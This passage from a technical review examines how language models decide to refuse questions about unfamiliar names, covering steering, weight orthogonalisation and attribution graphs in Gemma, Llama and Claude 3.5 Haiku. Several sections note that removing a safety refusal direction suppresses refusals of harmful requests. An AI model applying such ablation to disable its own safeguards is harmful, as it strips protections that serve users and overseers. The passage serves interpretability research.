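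These results are consistent with a recognition signal that controls how strongly the model attends to a name without affecting whether the information there is correct. Names with many stored associations are usually familiar, so the results are also consistent with the associations attracting attention directly, without a separate recognition signal.

### Attention after training on new facts

Famous and obscure names always differ in both the facts the model has stored about them and the attention they receive, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of attention. A better test would reduce the attention while keeping the facts in place. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, which studies what happens when further training teaches a model new facts.

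In one experiment, researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 of them, the "known" people. They then trained it to answer questions about 1,000 of the known people and tested it on the other 1,000. In some versions, they replaced all the training questions of one kind, such as those about birth years, with questions about people whose biographies were not in the training data. Every version was trained on the same biographies of the test people, so any difference in the test results had to come from the training on questions.

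Training on unfamiliar birth years cut accuracy on the test people's birth years from 54.9% to 25.2%. The drops for the other three kinds of fact were similar. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a related drop of about 15 percentage points in accuracy on known facts outside the training set as a model learned new facts. Accuracy remained stable when the training set contained no new facts.

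Dang and colleagues also measured attention to the person's name at the point where the answer begins, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. As the share of unfamiliar facts in the training questions rose, accuracy and attention to the name both fell. They fell faster when the researchers left out the remaining familiar facts of the same kind. The model attended more to names and answered more accurately when it was trained on the unfamiliar facts first and a smaller set of familiar ones last than when it was trained on the same examples in shuffled order. When familiar facts made up 20% of the examples, accuracy on the invented people approached that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Ending with familiar facts worked even for kinds of fact that the final set did not cover, so the improvement did not come simply from practice with the right type of answer.

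In this experiment, the model retrieves its stored facts less well while attending less to the name, as the second premise predicts. To test whether the loss of attention causes the errors, Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the output of every attention layer during training. Errors fell substantially on the kind of question that had been most affected and on a separate set of real questions from Wikidata. On the Wikidata questions, however, attention to the name dropped further with the penalty than without it.

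Dang and colleagues attribute the extra drop to the penalty preventing the increase in attention to names that training on familiar facts normally produces. When they applied the penalty to a model trained only on familiar facts, attention to names fell by 9.21% and accuracy by 3.67% relative to ordinary training. On the Wikidata questions, however, accuracy improved while attention to the name declined, so the penalty can't have improved accuracy there by restoring attention to the name. The penalty applied to everything the attention layers output, including information from the rest of the question.

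The way the errors spread suggests that much of the change lies outside the name. Dang and colleagues tested the trained models on reworded questions. Performance dropped by 16.6% when a question had similar wording to the training questions but a different meaning, as when "an odd number" became "an even number". It dropped by only 6.7% when the meaning was the same but the wording was different. The model computes the query from the whole question, whereas the key at the name depends only on the name and the words before it. The strong effect of wording therefore points more to the query than to the key, although words before the name could affect both. Dang and colleagues did not record any recognition latents, and a change in the query could reduce attention to a name while recognition stayed the same.

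## Steering a chat model into and out of "I don't know"

The last two premises of the gate hypothesis are that a chat model leans towards "I can't answer" by default and that recognising the name suppresses this tendency. If both are true, changing the recognition signal inside the model should turn answers into refusals and refusals into answers.

A model can decline a question for several reasons. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of prompts that isolate three of them. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" calls for a knowledge refusal because the novel does not exist, but the same question about "Pride and Prejudice" has an answer. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock calls for a safety refusal, even if the model could write one. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than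 one film has that title.

Ferrando and colleagues counted a reply as a knowledge refusal if the model gave a reason such as missing information or lack of access to a database. The reply about Michael Batkin is an example.

### Adding the recognition directions

Ferrando and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities, such as "Where was born the player Leo Barnhorst?" (their wording). For each question, they added the direction of one recognition latent, scaled by a coefficient α, to the residual stream at the entity token and at the later tokens that mark the end of the user's instruction. They used separate validation data to choose an α of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. They then searched the replies for common refusal phrases, such as "I don't have access to real-time information". As a control, they steered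 with ten random SAE latents at the same layer and α.

Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse nearly all of them, for all four entity types, and also made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it turned a refusal about an unknown player, Wilson Brown, into an invented answer.

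The replies about Leo Barnhorst at different strengths of the unknown-entity direction show how the effect develops:

| α | Reply, in short |
|---|---|
| 0 | He was born in Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | He was born in Germany |
| 200–300 | No access to real-time information |
| 400 | No information found about a player of this name |
| 500 | The question seems to be about a professional soccer player |
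| 600 | Unable to give details of his birthplace |
| 700 | Please give the correct spelling of the name |
| 800–1,000 | The question seems to be about "Leo Barnhart", a soccer player |

In this example, the refusals begin when the added vector is about the same length as the original one. Stronger steering also causes errors. At a steering strength of 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, the model starts to describe the wrong kind of athlete, and from 700 upwards its replies begin with stray characters.

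The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already refused most questions about unknown entities, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested it on known ones. Steering with the unknown-entity direction increased its refusals, but steering with the known-entity direction did not reduce them.

This asymmetry matters because the fourth premise is about the known-entity signal, while the experiments give much better support to the claim that a signal for unfamiliar names promotes refusal. The result in Gemma 2 2B might be weak because the model refuses only about a third of such questions unsteered, which leaves little room for the refusal rate to fall, but this can't explain the result in Llama. Another possible reason is that adding the known-entity direction doesn't remove the unknown-entity signal, so the model receives both at once.

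Even the slight fall in Gemma is hard to interpret, because adding a random direction can also remove refusals. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, steered five chat models on unanswerable questions that the models had declined to answer. Adding a random direction cut the refusal rate from 100% to between 58% and 82%, depending on the model.

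The choice of tokens to edit also affects what steering shows. The tokens that end the instruction come just before the reply, so editing them may trigger a refusal directly, without later layers using any signal from the name. Refusals rose by 12 percentage points when Che and Li pushed the unknown-entity latent equally far at the entity token alone, and by 46 points, on a separate sample of questions, when they edited every token from the name to the end of the prompt. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on editing the later tokens.

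### Removing a direction from the weights

Ferrando and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, in which they prevented the model from writing the unknown-entity direction at all. The method is called weight orthogonalisation. It changes every matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream:

W_new = W − W dᵀ d

Here d is the latent's direction, a row vector with norm 1. W dᵀ gives the component of each row of W along d. Multiplying by d turns these components back into vectors, which the formula subtracts from the rows of W.

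For a two-dimensional example, let d = (0.6, 0.8) and let one row of W be (2, 1). The row's component along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2d = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Once every row of every such matrix is perpendicular to d, no part of the model can write along d, whatever the prompt.

The orthogonalised Gemma 2 2B refused far fewer of the questions about unknown entities. Refusals also fell in Llama 3.1 8B.

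This result provides a different kind of evidence from steering, which shows only that the model can respond to a direction. Orthogonalisation removes the component along d rather than pushing it to an unusually high value, and the refusals that disappear are ones the model would have produced without any intervention. A fall in refusals therefore suggests that the model's own refusals depend on something along d.

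Orthogonalisation removes the direction at every layer and every token, so the result can't show where the direction mattered, and the effect need not come from the recognition signal at the name. Che and Li compared removing a direction at one place with removing it everywhere, using a direction they had fitted to prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting the component along this direction to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while removing the direction at all layers and tokens lowered them by 45 points on the same 100 prompts.

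Orthogonalisation can also remove more than one signal. An SAE has many more latents than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, and every latent whose direction overlaps with d loses part of its effect. The ten random latents were a control only for adding a direction. Orthogonalising the model against random latents as well would show how much of the fall is specific to the unknown-entity direction.

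### How the count of refusals depends on the scoring rule

Che and Li repeated the steering experiment on a larger scale, with 400 questions about unknown entities, 100 for each entity type. They used the same latent in the same chat model and set α to 400, the lower end of the original range. They also changed how they counted refusals. A language model read each reply and assigned it to one of six categories, four of which count as knowledge refusals. They then scored the same replies with the original phrase matching:

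| Scoring rule | Refusals without steering | Refusals with steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 130 (32.5%) | 369 (92.3%) | +59.8 points |
| Model judge | 132 (33.0%) | 316 (79.0%) | +46.0 points |

The two rules give almost the same total for the unsteered model, but their totals differ by 53 replies for the steered one, probably because they treat mixed replies differently. If a reply contains a statement that the model has no access to such information, followed by a birthplace, phrase matching counts it as a refusal because it contains a refusal phrase. The judge's instructions were to count any reply that supplies an answer as an answer, even if it also contains refusal language.

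Lim and colleagues found many such replies when they steered other models towards refusal. In Qwen 3.5, 60% of the replies both refused and attempted an answer, while only 28% refused without attempting one. In Llama 3.1, 97% were full refusals. Phrase matching would not detect this difference.

The judge makes mistakes too, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on other replies) was 0.94 on 574 replies that two people had labelled.

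Steering has a large effect under either rule. By the judge's count, refusals rose by at least 42 percentage points for every entity type, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall increase is 40.5 to 51.5 points. But by that count, about four in five replies are refusals, rather than "nearly all", and some of the apparent refusals may still give the user an invented fact. With steering, 197 replies changed from an answer to a refusal, but 13 changed in the opposite direction.

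### Asking the model whether it knows a name

A chat model might use a recognition signal to decide whether to answer a factual question without being able to report on that signal. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and repeated the question with other entities and entity types. They measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", so a positive difference means the model favours "Yes".

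Adding the unknown-entity direction at the names of known entities reduced the difference, while adding the known-entity direction at the names of unknown entities increased it only slightly. The control was a random SAE latent added at the same strength. Results in Gemma 2 9B were similar.

Even without steering, the model favoured "Yes" for unknown entities, so the unknown-entity latent at its ordinary strength does not outweigh this bias. The model can therefore wrongly answer "Yes" even when the latent is active and could shift the answer if amplified.

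The question does not ask for any fact about the entity. If the recognition directions only changed how strongly attention heads copy facts such as a player's team, there would be no obvious reason for the answer to change. The result therefore suggests that the directions influence more than fact retrieval, but the effect is small, so it is weak evidence for a general form of self-knowledge.

### How much knowledge refusals share with safety refusals

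Steering with the unknown-entity direction might work because it signals to later layers that information is missing, or because it activates a general refusal mechanism. Which explanation is more plausible depends partly on how much refusals caused by missing information have in common with other refusals inside a model.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues had already found a single direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found several independent directions that control refusal.

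In 2026, several groups extended the method to knowledge refusals. They took the average activation on prompts a model should decline, subtracted the average on similar prompts it should answer, and treated the difference as the direction for that kind of refusal. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. For instance, a request for someone's phone number can concern a fictional person, which calls for a knowledge refusal, or a real private person, which calls for a safety refusal. The other two prompts in each set were close variants that the model should answer. The similarity they found was much higher than in the other studies:

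| Study | Questions the model cannot answer | Cosine with the safety direction |
|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Fictional entities in ordinary factual questions | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems, false premises | 0.25–0.68 |
| Son and colleagues | Fictional or unsupported targets in sensitive requests | 0.70–0.79 |

The differences probably reflect the prompts as well as the models. Son and colleagues drew both kinds of request from areas such as personal data, fraud and cybersecurity. This removes differences in topic, but a model may refuse to find a fictional person's phone number partly for privacy reasons, which would make the two directions look more alike. Itai and colleagues used prompts closer to the questions about Jordan and Batkin and found the smallest overlap.

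Even a cosine of 0.19 is well above what chance would produce for two random directions in Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions, and it doesn't guarantee that the two behaviours are independent. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction while the model was answering a question about who played a certain film character, it stopped expressing doubt and invented an actress. Wollschläger and colleagues likewise found that intervening on one direction can affect how another behaves, even when the two are perpendicular.

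In experiments by Son and colleagues, a simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the model's activations also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. But a classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The signals specific to each kind of refusal diverged sharply only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing, through a mechanism that both kinds share, and then specifies the reason.

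Experiments that remove a direction also suggest that safety refusals partly overlap with other kinds of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete, impossible to settle or beyond the model's abilities. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30–50% of these other requests. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan removed each direction in turn from Llama 3.1 8B. Lim and colleagues report that Aaliyan found knowledge and safety refusals do not depend on the same dominant direction. They also found that steering models away from admitting ignorance made them less likely to decline harmful requests.

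Steering with any of Joad and colleagues' eleven directions raised refusals in much the same way, so the wording of the refusals is better evidence of what a direction represents than the rise in their number. Lim and colleagues steered three models on harmless trivia questions. With the direction for unanswerable questions, 87–96% of the replies cited missing information, uncertainty or a false premise. With the safety direction, 96–100% cited harm or policy, or used the stock phrases of a safety refusal.

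The replies that Che and Li collected can be read in the same way. Steering with the unknown-entity latent more than doubled the number of refusals but hardly changed the mix of reasons given:

| Type of refusal | Share without steering | Share with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the answer | 39% | 37% |
| Rejecting the entity or the premise | 33% | 33% |
| Claimed inability, such as no access to data | 22% | 25% |
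| Explicit refusal | 6% | 5% |

The steered model declines in the same ways it normally declines questions about unfamiliar names, and the share of explicit refusals does not grow. That share should have grown if the latent mainly activated the machinery for safety refusals. This suggests that the latent's direction acts specifically on knowledge refusals, or at least that it acts before the reason for refusing is determined.

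### Does chat training reuse the base model's signal?

Ferrando and colleagues chose the recognition latents using the base version of Gemma 2 and SAEs trained on that model's activations. Yet the latents' directions also change refusals in the chat version. The researchers take this as a sign that chat training repurposed a signal the base model already had.

Part of this claim is well supported. Che and Li's tests show that the same latents still separate known from unknown names in the chat version. Steering shows that adding the unknown-entity direction causes the chat model's later layers to produce a refusal. Orthogonalisation is better evidence for reuse because it affects refusals the chat model produces without steering, but it doesn't isolate the recognition signal from anything else that lies along the same direction.

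Chat training may have strengthened an existing link between recognition and refusal, and the experiments do not show that it created one. A chat model starts from the base model's weights, so many directions should keep their effects. The unknown-entity direction may already have made the base model more likely to say it doesn't know. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse a substantial share of requests.

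Chat training may also have added new signals. An SAE trained on a base model can describe only directions that occur in that model's activations, so the search would have missed any separate signal for "decline this question" that chat training created. If such a signal exists, the base model's recognition signal might be only one of several inputs to a refusal, or a minor one.

Son and colleagues gave three chat models further training on both kinds of refusal and compared them before and after. The extra training did not merge the knowledge and safety directions, whose similarity fell slightly, for example from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama 3 8B. Because all three models had already gone through chat training, the comparison does not show how the link between recognition and refusal first arose.

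A more direct test would ask the base model and several stages of the chat model the same questions in the same format, adding the unknown-entity direction at the same relative strength. If the base model kept guessing while later versions increasingly refused, training would have built the connection between the direction and refusal. The test would also need to use values from the latent's natural range, because Che and Li found that such values barely changed refusals in the finished chat model.

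## The default "can't answer" pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to find which parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku produce a refusal when nobody intervenes on the model. The graphs cover the questions about Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph starts from one output token on one prompt and works backwards. It shows how much each active feature raised or lowered other features and the token's logit. The MLP layers make this hard to calculate because the effects of their neurons are not additive, so Ameisen and colleagues replace these layers with a cross-layer transcoder.

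A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of rebuilding the residual stream it predicts what the MLP would have output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)),  ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream that the features at layer ℓ read, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. The transcoder Lindsey and colleagues used for Haiku has 30 million features.

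The transcoder's predictions are imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. When they study a particular prompt, they correct these errors with error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoder failed to predict and have no interpretation. They also keep the attention weights, and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream, at their values from the original run.

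After these adjustments, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It may still compute that output differently, so the graph is only a hypothesis about how the original model works.

Apart from each feature's activation threshold, everything in the substitute model is now linear. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

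where a_s is the source's activation and w(s → t) adds up all the direct paths between the two, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The target's total input is the sum of these contributions, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error nodes:

h_t = Σ_s A(s → t)

A positive contribution raises the target and a negative one inhibits it. If the total falls below the threshold, the target's activation is zero.

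Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning algorithm typically removes about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them most, and group features with similar roles by hand, so names such as "known answer" are human interpretations.

In Ameisen and colleagues' graph of the test model completing "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" activate features that favour sports in general. "Michael Jordan" activates features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing either group of features strongly affected the answer but affected the other group much less, so the two paths run in parallel.

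### Why the model apologises for Batkin

Without the chat format, Haiku completes the sentence about Batkin's sport with a guess, "Pickleball". When a chat user asks for his sport in one word, Haiku assigns a 99.7% probability to "I", the first word of "I apologize".

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from this word. Features related to sports are active here too and still promote naming a sport, but a parallel path towards the apology is stronger. The "can't answer" features are at the centre of that path. In other conversations, they are active when the assistant corrects or questions the premise of a question, or says it has too little information.

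The "can't answer" features receive positive input from features that fire on text in the chat format, whatever the user asks. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate a group of unfamiliar-name features, which also provide input to the "can't answer" features.

The label "unfamiliar name" comes from these features' role in the graph. The texts that activate them show only that they fire consistently on last names. Unlike the latents in Gemma, which track what the model knows, the features in Haiku may respond to last names in general unless something suppresses them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest something similar, describing the features as active by default whenever a name appears.

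### How a familiar name prevents the apology

A graph traced back from "Basketball" would not explain why Haiku doesn't apologise when asked about Jordan, because such graphs contain only active features and the "can't answer" features are barely active on this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues therefore examined the inputs to the "can't answer" features and found that all of these inputs were inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt.

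Some of the inhibition comes directly from features related to Michael Jordan. The rest comes from known-answer and known-entity features, which the Jordan features activate. These are active when the user asks about people or things the assistant is likely to know about. The unfamiliar-name features are nearly inactive, so they no longer add to the tendency to refuse.

Inhibition can decide whether the model answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat format adds 4 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, an unfamiliar name adds 2 and a known answer subtracts 7. If the feature is active only when the total is above zero, the chat format alone activates it, and a known answer turns it off.

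| Prompt | Chat format | Unfamiliar name | Known answer | Total input | Activation | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Apology |
| Jordan | 4 | 0 | −7 | −3 | 0 | "Basketball" |

For Jordan, the threshold sets the total of −3 to zero. The "can't answer" feature then has no effect on the output, and the paths that favour "Basketball" determine the reply. The known-answer contribution carries no information about basketball, so in this example it only turns off the "can't answer" feature.

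The measured activations differ less sharply. The known-answer group is partly active even when the model has no answer, reaching 28% of its Jordan-prompt level on the Batkin prompt. The "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name groups are at 10% or less of their Batkin-prompt levels on the Jordan prompt.

### Interventions on the two prompts

To test the graphs, Lindsey and colleagues changed each group of features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the probabilities of the reply's first token before and after each change. At a strength of +5×, they set the group to five times its reference level, which is the higher of its levels on the two unaltered prompts. A negative strength pushes the model in the opposite direction, which goes further than switching the group off.

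| Prompt | Group changed | Strength | Main results for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | "I" (start of apology) 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10× | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 11.5% |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5× | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | Unfamiliar name | −20× | "Chess" 88% |
| Jordan | None | – | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20× | "I" 54%, "Basketball" 34%, "None" 11% |
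| Jordan | Known answer | −20× | Start of words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | Unfamiliar name | +20× | "Basketball" 99% |

The best support for the claim that recognition suppresses refusal comes from raising the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt. The probability of an apology fell from 99.7% to about 9%, and the activations of both the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" groups fell to about a third of their original levels or less. In Gemma 2 and Llama, however, adding the known-entity direction hardly reduced refusals. Haiku's replies are also consistent with the features allowing an answer without determining what it is. It named a seemingly random sport, most often chess, but if the features had carried Jordan's sport, it should have answered "Basketball".

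Lowering the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt had a less clear effect. The most likely next token sometimes began a word that suggests doubt, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", but it could also begin "Playoffs", which does not. The usual apology was not among the most likely replies, so the intervention disrupted the answer without producing the refusal that Haiku gives for Batkin.

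Raising the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse. "Basketball" remained at 99%, and the "can't answer" features stayed at about 8% of their level for Batkin. Stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. In the invented example, multiplying the unfamiliar-name contribution by 20 would give 4 − 7 + 40 = 37, which should produce a firm refusal, but the real features evidently don't combine so simply.

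Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the strengths needed were also high compared with the features' ordinary activations, and conclude that the features and connections they found "capture only a part of the story". With the invented numbers, if a known answer contributed −7, adding it at its ordinary strength to the Batkin prompt would bring the total from 6 to −1 and end the refusal. If the refusal persists at 1× but ends at 5×, the ordinary contribution must lower the total by at least 1.2 but less than 6. A contribution of −2, for example, would cancel only half of the chat format's input on the Jordan prompt, so the features for Jordan himself, or others missing from the graph, would have to cancel the rest.

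High steering strengths also limit what the unfamiliar-name result on the Batkin prompt can show. Multiplying the unfamiliar-name contribution of 2 by −20 gives a total of 4 − 40 = −36, which easily ends the refusal. Removing the contribution would leave 4, and the "can't answer" feature would stay active. The chess replies therefore don't establish that Haiku's ordinary refusal depends on the unfamiliar-name features.

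In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a Stanford lecture on the paper he co-authored, Batson says that such overcorrection is often necessary, probably because other mechanisms do the same job. This is plausible, since a network with several routes to an answer may compensate when researchers weaken one. But overcorrection would also be necessary if the group they changed normally contributed little.

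Another limitation is that the intervention results cover only the first token of the reply. In Haiku, "I" is a good sign of a refusal because developers trained the model to begin refusals with "I apologize". In other models, the opening can be misleading. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B so that its replies began like refusals, but only about a third were refusals and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the same opening words without changing the model's internal state gave the same proportion. The 54% for "I" on the Jordan prompt is therefore the probability that Haiku starts a refusal, and the share of complete refusals could be lower.

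### What "default" means

Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as "skeptical of user requests by default". Batson describes it more informally as "just an always I don't know to any question". Both mean that the "can't answer" features receive positive input from the chat format itself, whatever the user asks. They don't mean that refusal is the model's most common reply.

It is less certain that the chat format's input is enough to cause a refusal by itself. The Batkin prompt contains both the chat format and an unfamiliar name, so its graph can't show what the format would do alone. Suppose the "can't answer" feature in the invented example had a threshold of 5. The chat format and the unfamiliar name together would still cause a refusal (4 + 2 = 6), but the chat format alone would not. Haiku would then lean towards refusal by default, but would need further input to refuse.

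If the chat format alone is enough to produce the tendency to refuse, refusal doesn't require a signal that a name is unfamiliar, because any question that fails to activate the known-answer features will lead to a refusal. Otherwise, something about the question must add to the tendency. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart for questions about people, since the unfamiliar-name features may be active for any name that the model doesn't recognise.

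Setting the unfamiliar-name features to exactly zero on the Batkin prompt would show whether the remaining input is enough to make Haiku apologise. Questions about obscure facts that involve no names would be another test, because the unfamiliar-name features should be inactive on them.

The default also appears to operate only when the model is acting as the assistant. Lindsey and colleagues attribute it to the later training that discourages the assistant from guessing. The contrast between "Pickleball" and the apology fits this explanation, but the two prompts differ in more than the chat format. The first is an unfinished sentence, which makes an apology an unlikely continuation, while the second is a question. A cleaner comparison would ask the model the same question with and without the chat format.

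### How much a few prompts can establish

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, states as a fact about Claude's behaviour that the model declines to speculate unless something inhibits this reluctance. The paper's claim is more limited, because Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in particular contexts. They suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it.

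"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its examples as a biased sample. The graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the paper presents the successes. Batson says that about 40% of prompts reveal some non-trivial part of what the model is doing, which is a looser standard. Even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the "can't answer" pathway is easy to see on the Batkin prompt but other refusals work differently, selecting clear graphs would make this pathway look more general than it is.

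Lindsey and colleagues reduced the risk of reading a pattern into the results by choosing the labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, and by reporting the interventions that failed. They regard changes in the final reply as better evidence than changes in other features, because their method holds some layers at the altered values, so certain effects on features within those layers agree with the graph automatically.

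The account of knowledge refusals is based on only a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests more broadly. They drew graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen strongly interconnected features that repeatedly influenced the refusals. A similar survey of knowledge refusals could cover questions about people, places, scientific facts and recent events, and record how active the "can't answer" features are on each.

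Ameisen and colleagues have a way to estimate how features interact across many texts, but it works poorly for inhibition. It starts from the direct weight V(i, j) between features i and j and scales it by how strongly the two are active together:

V_scaled(i, j) = V(i, j) · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

E is the average over many texts. The scaling removes connections between features that never occur together, which would otherwise clutter the results. But if a known-answer feature always turns off a "can't answer" feature, the product a_i a_j is zero on every text, so the estimated connection is zero no matter how strong the inhibition is. The method is better suited to testing the other half of the account, that chat-format features activate the "can't answer" features.

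Another option is to compare graphs across names and wordings. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares the graphs for five differently worded prompts about each entity to see how many features they share. The overlap was 1.4 to 3 times as high in early layers as in late ones, where features were more specific to the entity. A group that appears in one graph for Jordan may therefore include features specific to him. Some of Haiku's known-answer features also appear for a question about an AI researcher, which suggests that at least part of the group is more general.

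### Evidence from open-weight models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Haiku's activations, but they can look for the same pathway in models with public weights. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an attempt to do this in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model assigned "basketball" a probability of 72.8%. With Batkin's name instead, it assigned 12.1% to "golf" and 3.4% to "basketball".

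The experimenter identified 4,697 transcoder features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin, and added them to the Batkin prompt. At their ordinary strength, the features raised the probability of "basketball" to 8.7%. At twice that strength, "basketball" became the most likely answer, at 12.5%. At five times the ordinary strength, it fell to 1.6% and the output broke down.

The post treats this as consistent with the mechanism in Haiku, but the model's replies suggest a different one. Haiku's known-answer features produced chess for Batkin, whereas the features from Gemma produced Jordan's sport, so they evidently carried facts about Jordan as well as any signal that he is familiar. The experiment also can't test whether recognition inhibits a default refusal, because a base model doesn't have one.

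The post's controls make it seem less likely that Gemma has a small, general recognition circuit. Removing the 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points on the Jordan prompt, but removing the same number of random features lowered it about as much. The experimenter also found 106 features active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names. Removing these caused a drop of only 1.8%, compared with an average of 7.0% for 535 random features. However, these experiments tested only fact recall, so they could have missed a group of features that mattered only for refusal.

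Studies of chat models are more relevant to the default, and some suggest the opposite arrangement. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It measured the logit of the most likely token that begins an answer, minus the logit of the most likely token that begins an admission of ignorance. A positive difference means the model favours answering. The sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

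They then identified the attention heads and MLP layers that affect the difference. The components favouring an answer acted mainly in earlier layers, while those favouring admitting ignorance acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the models still favoured answering 27% of the questions that had no supported answer. In these models, an answer seems to form first, and refusal then acts as a correction.

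This contradicts the account of Haiku less directly than it may seem to. A default tendency to refuse is present whatever the question, and it can act in early or late layers. The selection method would also tend to miss it, because the method looks for components that behave differently on answerable and unanswerable questions. If a component favoured refusal by 3 logits on every question, it would show no difference and the method would exclude it. The questions also differ, since many lacked a definite answer or came with a passage that omitted it, and neither case depends on recognising a name.

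Kazei's results challenge this account more directly. Of 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. All the refused questions were about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly all of them included a year. The model refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, although it answered about two thirds of them wrongly. Kazei also found a distinct feature for the opening of refusals but no comparable feature for invented answers. This suggests that the model tries to answer by default, even when it lacks the fact, and refuses only in response to a specific cue.

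The obscure questions are an imperfect test because many of them concern familiar subjects. One asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. A model that recognises the Academy Awards might suppress its refusal even if it can't recall the winner, as the account of Haiku would predict. Questions about obscure people would be a better test, and models clearly differ on these. Without steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused only about a third of questions about unknown entities, whereas Llama 3.1 8B refused most of them. If Gemma has a default tendency to refuse, it is usually too weak to prevent an answer even when the name is unknown.

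Differences in training may explain some of the variation in how strongly chat models default to refusal. Kazei notes that the developers of Llama 3 trained it on refusals generated for questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly. The Qwen3 technical report describes no such step.

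## Familiar names without known answers

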